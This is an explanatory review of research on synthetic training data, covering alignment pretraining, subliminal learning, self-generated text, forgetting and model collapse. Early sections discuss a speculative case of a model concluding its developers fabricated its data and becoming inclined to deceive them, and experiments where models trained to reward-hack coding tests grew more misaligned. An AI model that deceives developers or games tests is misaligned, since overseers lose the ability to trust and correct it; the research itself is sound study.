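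The synthetic documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents. After both models went through the same chat training and were given a prompt asking for good behaviour, the share on matched questions was 34% without the documents and 9% with them. Removing most existing discussion of AI from the training data had a smaller effect, lowering the share on matched questions from 45% to 31%. If the models discounted the synthetic text, the discount was too small to cancel its effect. But unlike most text about AI on the web, these documents were written to address decisions like those in the test.

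*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay, argues that the technique may work on today's models but fail on more capable ones. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events invented in the synthetic documents. A capable model could therefore work out that its developers had fabricated a large part of what it read. The essay compares such a model to a child who turns against their parents after discovering that they hid the outside world. A model that took on a similar character might be inclined to deceive its developers. The author calls the argument speculative and recommends honest training data instead.

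The essay cites implicit meta-learning as evidence that models treat documents differently depending on their quality. One commenter replied that Slocum and colleagues had since found that a source's apparent reliability matters little. The commenter also saw no reason why a model would resent early training that gave it good values more than ordinary chat training, which also changes its behaviour.

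Another reply was that a model could react this way only if it understood its situation during pretraining, or could later recall individual documents well enough to reason about them. By then, it would have trained on synthetic text made for many purposes and would have no obvious reason to object to these documents in particular. The essay's author answered that documents about the world differ from, say, synthetic maths exercises, because they interfere with what the model believes to be real.

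A model that recognises documents as fabricated might learn less from them, which would make alignment pretraining less effective. It might also draw conclusions about the people who made them, which could make it dangerous. These two predictions need separate evidence. Slocum and colleagues' results count against the first, at least for plausible claims and the models they tested. The results hardly bear on the second, because the researchers tested whether models believed the implanted claims and did not test what models concluded about their developers.

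### Does the difference in scale matter?

The essay's author also doubts that Slocum and colleagues' results apply to pretraining, because they used about 20 million synthetic tokens, while the author says alignment pretraining uses 11 billion. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens in total, but roughly half described misaligned AI and were used to train a different model. Each model therefore trained on about 5.5 billion, still about 275 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used.

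Slocum and colleagues used more synthetic text per subject, however. All 20 million of their tokens were about one claim, while Tice and colleagues spread their documents over 2,671 scenarios, or about 2 million tokens per scenario. Synthetic documents also made up half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training, compared with about 1% of the tokens in alignment pretraining.

Scale could also matter because in pretraining a model reads fabricated documents alongside hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. If the fabricated documents share a style and conflict with what the rest of the data says about AI, the style marks text that doesn't help the model predict the rest, as the unreliable tags did in implicit meta-learning. A model can't learn this from finetuning on one self-consistent set of documents. Tice and colleagues' results show no obvious discount, but a 6.9-billion-parameter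 model may be too small to make the connection, and they didn't test whether their models could recognise the documents as synthetic.

Slocum and colleagues found that, across models from one to 72 billion parameters, belief in the claims used in training stayed level or grew stronger with size. Belief was also very strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, although they had to train it on conversations. Models released since then are considerably more capable, so this trend is only limited evidence of how they would respond.

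Two experiments used between 20 million and 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text. In the first, described in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 200 million tokens that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and models that learn to do it sometimes become misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny hoped that a model that considered reward hacking acceptable would not develop this other misalignment.

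The trained model seemed to hold the belief, even in debate. But after it learned to hack coding tests, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Telling the original model in its prompt that hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents backfired because they strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. The model's distrust of its developers was probably not the cause. In another experiment, documents had the intended effect when they linked hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model had not made before. As with the egregious claims, problems arose when the documents contradicted something the model had already learned. The result also shows that a model can pass most of Slocum and colleagues'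 behavioural tests even if the belief does not guide later training as expected.

Baines and colleagues trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of synthetic documents. In one experiment, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign ships' crews by a fictional charter instead of by price. They then finetuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured price lowered this rate to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The synthetic documents evidently had a more durable effect on what the model said than on what it did. Without human-written documents for comparison, we can't tell whether the synthetic documents' origin contributed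 to this.

None of these experiments found a model that distrusted its training data. At present, fabricated documents seem more likely to confuse a model. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and found that finetuning on documents about a single false claim destroyed much of their ability to tell. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists further side effects of the method, including damage to a model's capabilities and to the consistency of its preferences.

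People on both sides of the dispute favour telling models which documents are synthetic and what they are for. Slocum and colleagues' warnings suggest that a model told this can still learn plausible claims. But the wording would need testing, because a label that led the model to treat the documents as a role to play might stop it from learning the behaviour they describe.

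## Is a model's own text better training data for it than another model's?

A model's own text is sometimes better training data for it than another model's, at least for small models. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, on text from four models, and it improved most after training on its own text. The model might recognise its own text and learn from it differently, or the result could arise simply because the model that wrote the text and the model that learns from it make nearly the same predictions.

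### Four sources for one student

Each source model generated text when prompted with only the token that marks the start of a document. Alemohammad and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with test questions but did not filter the text further. They trained the student, a base model, on 5 million tokens from one source at a time, for 40 epochs.

The student's own text helped most, especially with reasoning and code. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came second. Qwen3-8B is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B but had a different training recipe, and its text helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B, from another family, helped least and often made the student worse.

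To test whether Qwen's text was better training data in general, the researchers also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B. On the tests where LLaMA could improve, Qwen's text did no better than LLaMA's own, and on two of them it did worse. The value of the text therefore depended on which model was trained on it.

Training the Qwen student on its own text also worked better than training it on the same amount of Common Corpus, a public multilingual collection of pretraining text. Common Corpus gave no gain on school maths problems and steadily lowered the coding score, though it did about as well as the student's own text on general knowledge and truthfulness. This is weak evidence about human-written text in general, because Common Corpus differs from the student's output in language and subject as well as in origin.

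For some models, the gains were also limited to a few kinds of test, and some gains did not last. LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained on its own text in the same way, improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension, but training on Common Corpus often worked as well or better. It did not improve at maths, and its coding score fell substantially. Qwen's gain in school maths peaked early in training and then faded. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that self-training brings out abilities a model already has. This fits the results, but it would be more convincing if they had predicted which abilities would improve.

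### Why likelihood didn't predict the ranking

Similarity to the test questions can't explain the maths gains. The researchers split Qwen's text by how closely it resembled the questions in the school maths test, and the student improved about equally after training on either part.

Average likelihood can't explain the ranking either. The student's average loss was 9.10 nats per token on its own text and 9.01 on LLaMA's, yet training on its own text improved its reasoning, while training on LLaMA's had no effect or did harm. LLaMA's average loss was 8.88 on its own text and 8.93 on Qwen's.

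These losses are very high. In Janga and Zhan's test, GPT-2 averaged about 3.5 nats on human passages. A loss of 9.1 means the student gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 9,000, so much of this text must have been close to gibberish. The probable cause is the sampling temperature of 1.25. A temperature of T raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 1.25, probabilities of 80% and 20% become about 75% and 25%. Because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, the many unlikely ones together gain a large share of the probability.

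The student's loss on another source's text is H(q) + KL(q‖p), where H(q) is the source's own randomness and KL(q‖p) is the mismatch between source and student. Training can reduce only the mismatch, which may explain why equal losses can have opposite effects. Most of the loss on the student's own text probably came from randomness, while LLaMA's text probably had less randomness and more mismatch.

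At a temperature of 1, a model's own text involves no mismatch, and on average it doesn't move the weights at all:

average gradient = −Σ p(text) ∇ log p(text) = −∇ Σ p(text) = −∇ 1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible texts, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the student improved by training on such text, the improvement must have come from chance variation in a finite sample, repeated passes over it, or details such as the minimum length of 50 tokens. Qwen still improved slightly at this temperature, which is hard to explain as learning something new from the text.

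Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that text from a related model produces weight updates that better fit the student's existing structure, but they did not measure the updates. Tokenization could also contribute. Qwen and LLaMA split text differently, so a near-random string of LLaMA's tokens becomes a different string of tokens for Qwen.

### Less memorised text

Training a model on its own text also made it reproduce less of its pretraining data. The researchers gave two Pythia models the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages from that data and counted how many they continued word for word. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of memorised passages fell from about 540 to 34 for prose and from about 2,660 to 1,390 for code. The same model's scores on science questions and common-sense completions rose by about 2.5 and 1.5 points. Neither memorisation nor ability changed much when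 the learning rate was ten times lower.

The paper's abstract gives the fall as more than 95%, but only the smaller model's results on prose reach that figure. The Pythia experiments also did not include training on text from another source. Any finetuning strong enough to disturb the weights might erase rare passages, so the result doesn't show that the effect is specific to a model's own text.

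### Traits hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output has no apparent connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers. They finetune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal. It now often names cats.

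Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients. It is simplest when the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by squared error:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. Learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount **d**.
2. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about J**d**, where the matrix J converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The student's output is now wrong by that amount.
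3. One step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by αJᵀJ**d**, where α is the step size.
4. The overlap between the two changes is **d** · αJᵀJ**d** = α‖J**d**‖², which is never negative.

If the teacher learned the trait by gradient descent, **d** points downhill on the trait's loss, so a student that moves partly along **d** also moves downhill. Suppose the teacher's two weights changed by 3 and 4, and its output on numbers depends only on the first. The student's weights then change by 3α and 0, so the overlap with **d** is 9α. The student moves towards the teacher even though the numbers contain no information about the second weight. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its correction need not point along **d**.

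The argument covers only a single small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested it over a whole training run with small image networks that had 13 outputs. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of the outputs. A student with the same starting weights learned to copy only the other three, on images of random noise, and then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the gradients for copying and for classifying digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the three outputs just as well.

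In language models, the trait seems to pass through a direction in the activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt shifted the teacher's activations along one direction and that training on the numbers shifted the student's along a similar one. Removing the direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Restoring the student's original activations along its learned direction removed more than half of it.

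### How closely related must the two models be?

A student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting weights, but sharing them helps a great deal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers generated by teachers that favoured a particular animal, and control students on numbers from models with no added preference. The table gives the percentage of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

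| Teacher and student | Above every control (%) | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the effect requires shared starting weights.

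Part of the signal is how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect, and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%. A student from any model family could learn those frequencies, but one closely related to the teacher is much more likely to also acquire the teacher's preference.

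Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of responses when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't require LoRA.

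Subliminal learning can explain only part of the ranking that Alemohammad and colleagues found. It supports their claim that a text's effect depends on how closely source and student are related. But when a model trains on its own text, teacher and student have identical weights, so **d** is zero and the gradient argument predicts no change. Qwen2.5-7B also can't share starting weights with a student a fourteenth of its size. It more likely ranked second because the two models were pretrained on similar data.

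### Own answers and forgetting

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the model's own answers usually causes less forgetting than training on answers from people or other models. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) finetuned chat models on programming or maths, using either the datasets' reference solutions or the model's own correct ones. They also trained on the reference solutions with the loss excluding tokens to which the original model gave a probability below 40%. The table gives the average percentage change in scores on other tasks.

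| Model and new task | Reference solutions | Own solutions | Reference solutions without surprising tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, programming | −38.2 | −8.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | −36.7 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | −34.7 | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | −14.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Leaving 20% to 24% of the tokens out of the training loss worked about as well as using the model's own solutions. The model still read those tokens as context, so the text looked as foreign as before, but training no longer pushed the model towards tokens it gave low probability.

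As a model learns, text it wrote before training may no longer be close enough to its predictions to prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers that the models had generated at the start, and still found severe forgetting. There was little or no forgetting when the models generated new answers at the start of each pass. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct answers as it produces them, also caused little forgetting. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general-knowledge exam by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Finetuning on a larger model's answers raised the exam score by 11.1 points but lowered performance on other tasks by 38.5 points.

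Chen and colleagues' result for fixed answers seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result. The most likely reason is that the two groups trained their models with different strength. Wu and colleagues used LoRA throughout, while Chen and colleagues found that matching reinforcement learning on the new task usually required a high learning rate, which often caused severe forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's predictions on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. In a toy image task with many acceptable answers, they calculated which correct labels would move the network least. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, even though the network had not generated them. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task, but only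 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found that the proposed rule did not always hold.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that authorship itself doesn't matter. They taught Llama-3.2-1B a language for designing computer chips, and tried to preserve its other abilities by also training on general text. With ordinary next-token training, Llama's own text reduced forgetting, while text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, made it worse. When they penalised any change in Llama's full set of next-token probabilities on the general text, both texts almost eliminated forgetting. Llama's own text therefore helped because it recorded Llama's predictions, and the source of the text made no difference when the penalty preserved those predictions directly.

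Other recent experiments support the same conclusion. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) had a student model learn token by token from a copy of itself that could see the correct answer. Across 1,200 runs, the student forgot about as much whether it or the copy had written the text. However, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports more forgetting after ordinary finetuning on such a copy's saved answers than after learning from the student's own attempts.

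In *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), every distilled student trained on its own responses, but the teacher that scored them varied. With Qwen3-8B as its teacher, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.9 points in maths and 2.7 on other tasks. When the teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already learned maths by reinforcement learning, the student gained 6.2 points in maths and lost only 0.2 on other tasks. The student therefore got worse with a poorly matched teacher even though it trained on its own text.

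### Does the model have to recognise its own text?

The results of these experiments don't require a model to represent text as its own. Traits passed between Kitkana and Arora's image networks, which had no representation of authorship. The two students in Alemohammad and colleagues' comparison of sources were also unlikely to recognize their own text, because they were base models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The lower entropy that G. and Lindsey found on a model's own text was essentially absent at about two billion parameters and in a much larger base model.

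Shared weights, or just similar predictions, are therefore the simpler explanation. But a large chat model might also recognise its own text and learn from it differently. Its own text would be better training data under either explanation, so experimenters need a case where the two would lead to different results.

One option is to make both models' texts equally mismatched to the small model. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B use the same vocabulary, so a researcher can calculate the KL divergence between their predictions token by token. The researcher could then adjust the small model's sampling temperature until its own text is as mismatched as the large model's. If its own text were still better training data, mismatch alone would not explain the advantage. This would not prove that the small model recognises its own text, because the two texts would still differ in content in other ways.

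A more direct test would remove the authorship direction during training. The researcher would first find the direction that separates the model's own text from other models' text on the same topics. The vector that Ackerman and Panickssery used to change a model's claims of authorship would be a useful starting point, although they derived it from comparisons with human text. The researcher would then train four copies of the model, two on its own text and two on another model's. In one copy of each pair, the researcher would remove the direction from the activations at every token, and find it again at intervals in case training rebuilt it elsewhere. The quantity to compare is

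own-text advantage = score after own text − score after the other model's text

Removing the direction should shrink the advantage if it depends on recognition, but leave it about the same if it comes from shared weights. Removal also changes the model's predictions, so text it generated earlier would no longer quite match them, and that alone could shrink the advantage. The copies without the direction should therefore train on text that the model generated with the direction already removed. Removing an unrelated direction of similar strength from other copies would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the model.

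## When does training on synthetic text degrade a model?

Synthetic text does the most damage when each model learns only from the output of the model before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They describe an early stage, in which models lose information about rare events, and a late stage, in which their output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data. The damage is much smaller when developers keep the original data in the training set, and some kinds of synthetic text help in ordinary pretraining.

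### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a variance fully describe. Draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 numbers from the new one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean fits the sample slightly better than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

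expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With n = 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, and after 100 generations it is about 37% of the original.

Correcting the bias doesn't prevent collapse. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but each generation still multiplies the variance by a random factor. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations, while a few runs with large increases keep the average up. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, it typically falls to about 13%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with the corrected estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Ott (2025) analyses the same process in *Context Collapse* and finds that it collapses unless the samples grow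 fast enough or the old data stay in use.

The mean also drifts, because each new fit moves it by a random amount. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the original Gaussian and the latest one grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance. The growth also depends on using the corrected variance estimate. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the mean's steps shrink fast enough that its expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance.

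### Why rare events vanish first

As a Gaussian narrows, it loses its extreme values much faster than its ordinary ones. Suppose the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same. The share of samples more than one original standard deviation from the mean falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from about one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

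With words, the loss can be permanent. Imagine a model that only copies the word frequencies of its training text and then writes a text of the same length, M words. The chance that a word with frequency q doesn't appear at all is

(1 − q)ᴹ ≈ e^(−qM)

A word expected to appear once in the synthetic text is missing 37% of the time, compared with about once in 22,000 samples for a word expected to appear ten times. The next model gives the missing word a frequency of zero, so it can never come back. If the process continues for long enough, only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency.

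Schaeffer and colleagues note that losing all but one word would take a very long time. The expected number of generations is proportional to the size of the corpus multiplied by the entropy of its word frequencies. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. That estimate is for the loss of almost every word, but in the same simple model, a word that occurs once in the corpus has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, however large the corpus is.

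Besides copying frequencies, real language models give some probability to phrases absent from their training data, which can bring back lost material but also introduce errors. Shumailov and colleagues therefore list two causes of collapse in addition to finite samples: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

### The founding experiments

In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues finetuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The finetuned model generated a dataset of the same size, the next model trained on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. Finetuning on the real articles lowered perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data,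 performance degraded only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

These results were influential, but the test conditions were harsh. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Beam search leaves out unusual text by design, so the experiment can't show how much of the narrowing came from finite samples. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have generated.

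Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an increase without limit, the loss of rare data and smaller gains from additional data. They note that in an earlier version of the OPT experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That counts as collapse if any increase in error is enough, but not if the error must grow without limit.

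Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and they considered this collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took the levelling off as evidence that keeping old data avoids collapse.

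### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing all earlier data with each generation's output, as most previous work had done, and adding the output to the earlier data. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and sampled a new set of stories from each model. The loss on the original kind of story rose every generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. This was true for every model size and both sampling temperatures they tried, although the loss under replacement rose faster at the lower temperature, which makes the output less varied.

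Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which each model trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories. Performance still got worse, but more slowly. Both the original stories and the amount of text therefore mattered.

The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, in which a model learns a set of weights that predict a number from several inputs. Each generation, the latest model labels the same inputs, and random noise is added to the labels. Fitting only the new labels would give the old weights plus an error **e**. But when all n batches stay in the training set, the new batch has a weight of only 1/n:

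new weights = old weights + **e**/n

Squaring the errors turns 1/n into 1/n², so the expected test error after n generations is

first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. When new data replaces the old, each generation adds an error as large as the first model's, so the total after n generations is n times that error. The table shows how the error grows, with the first model's error set to 1. The last column is for new batches of real data.

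| Generation | Replace old data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep all data | Add real data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded even though the real data's share falls towards zero. However, the last column shows that after 100 generations the model is less accurate than the first despite training on 100 times as much data, whereas the same amount of real data would have cut the error by 99%.

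The bound is also limited to a simple model that can represent the true relationship exactly. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues add that future developers may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. In tests of that case, the loss seemed to stabilise, but nobody had proved that it must.

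### Why more data can stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether a model trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the dataset grows. They also study linear regression, but they assume that synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from real ones. With plenty of data,

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. It arises because fitting a single set of weights to both kinds of data produces a weighted average of the two rules. That average differs from the real rule by a fraction p of the gap between them, which becomes p²c² when squared.

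In this model, even a 1% synthetic share eventually stops more data from helping, but this may not matter until the dataset is very large. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With a 1% share, the floor on the error is 0.0001, and the ordinary error doesn't get that low until there are a million examples. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 10,000 examples.

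Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories generated by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more training data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment shows only the slowdown. Their theory predicts that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more. In GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, deeper networks had lower loss than shallower ones until about 30 billion tokens, and higher loss after that.

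In both sets of story experiments, the "real" text was also machine-written. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and Mixtral wrote the collection that Dohmatob and colleagues used. In this research, "real" means drawn from the same distribution as the test data. The theory is about a mismatch between two sources, whether or not a human wrote either one.

### Why the two results differ

The two theories are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit as the number of generations increases, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the amount of data in a single round increases. A model can have a bounded error and still gain nothing from more data, as in the "keep all data" column of the table.

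The two papers also make different assumptions about where the mismatch comes from. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models learned from finite, noisy samples, so giving the first model more real data would reduce the mismatch. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed as the dataset grows, as if the generator never improved.

The formulas roughly agree where they overlap. After many generations of accumulation, almost all the data are synthetic, so p is close to 1. If c² equals the first model's error, the floor p²c² is then about equal to that error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' exact result is up to 1.64 times as large because later generations add more noise.

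In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) similarly treat collapse as a change in how quickly models improve with scale. They support this with experiments on arithmetic and on text from Llama 2, and find that models can lose skills as well as stop improving.

How serious the problem is in practice therefore depends on how much synthetic text differs from what developers want and whether they keep adding good real text. Because developers keep their old data and filter it better over time, Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how quickly.

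### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Experiments in ordinary pretraining show that the type of synthetic text matters a great deal. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite web pages as clear prose, rewrite them as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from only keywords or an outline taken from the web. They trained models of up to three billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens and measured the loss on a varied set of English texts.

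| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share when mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten as clear prose | No better | About 30% |
| Rewritten as questions and answers | No better | About 50%, falling to 30% at larger scales |
| New textbooks | Clearly worse | Often under 5% at small scales, higher at larger ones |

With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss with five to ten times less training than web text alone. A mixture with one-third model-written textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. Rewriting probably works better because the original page supplies the facts and subject, while a model writing a textbook has to supply most of the content itself.

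Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. The estimated loss was lower for every mixture than for web text alone, which appears to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*. But these estimates extrapolate far beyond the training runs. The estimated loss was also lower for textbooks alone than for web text, even though textbooks did worse in the training runs.

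The comparison also breaks an assumption of the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that real training data come from the same distribution as the test data, but Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on other collections. If web text has a mismatch a² with the test text, synthetic text has a mismatch b², and the two errors are unrelated, a simple extension of the formula gives

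floor = (1 − p)²a² + p²b²

When b² is twice a², the floor is lowest at a synthetic share of one-third, where it is a third lower than for web text alone. Synthetic text can therefore improve a mixture even if it is worse than the web text, as long as its faults are different. This would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that mixtures beat purely synthetic data, but they did not test this explanation.

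### Tables, maths problems and tutorials

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used small language models to rewrite web pages as maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or tutorials. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, either all synthetic or half synthetic and half high-quality web text. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 12 tests. The model trained on the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8.

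| Format | Synthetic only | Half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding web text raised scores for three of the formats by more than a point. For maths problems, the difference was smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Niklaus and colleagues say that a model trained without web text is at risk of model collapse. The maths result gives little support for that, and the experiment covered only one generation.

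Niklaus and colleagues also varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat ordinary web text, and the best had 60% to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The studies used different prompts, generators and web text, but the most important difference may be how they measured performance. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used test questions. Many of the synthetic documents in the Niklaus study also contained questions and answers. Its table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points over ordinary web text but lowered the score on a test of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain comes from matching the format of the tests.

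Larger generators did not usually produce better training text. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced better text than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters for most prompts.

Variety in synthetic text seems to matter more than following instructions exactly. In a sample of maths problems, a Qwen model always included a problem and a solution, while a SmolLM2 model gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet across the four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher on average, at 16.6 compared with 14.5. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem". Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition template collapse. It can happen without repeated training, because one model can write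 repetitively from the start.

Rewriting also made low-quality web pages more useful for training. A model trained only on high-quality web text scored 11.8, compared with 8.8 for one trained on low-quality text. Replacing half of the high-quality text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. The researchers used these findings to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens.

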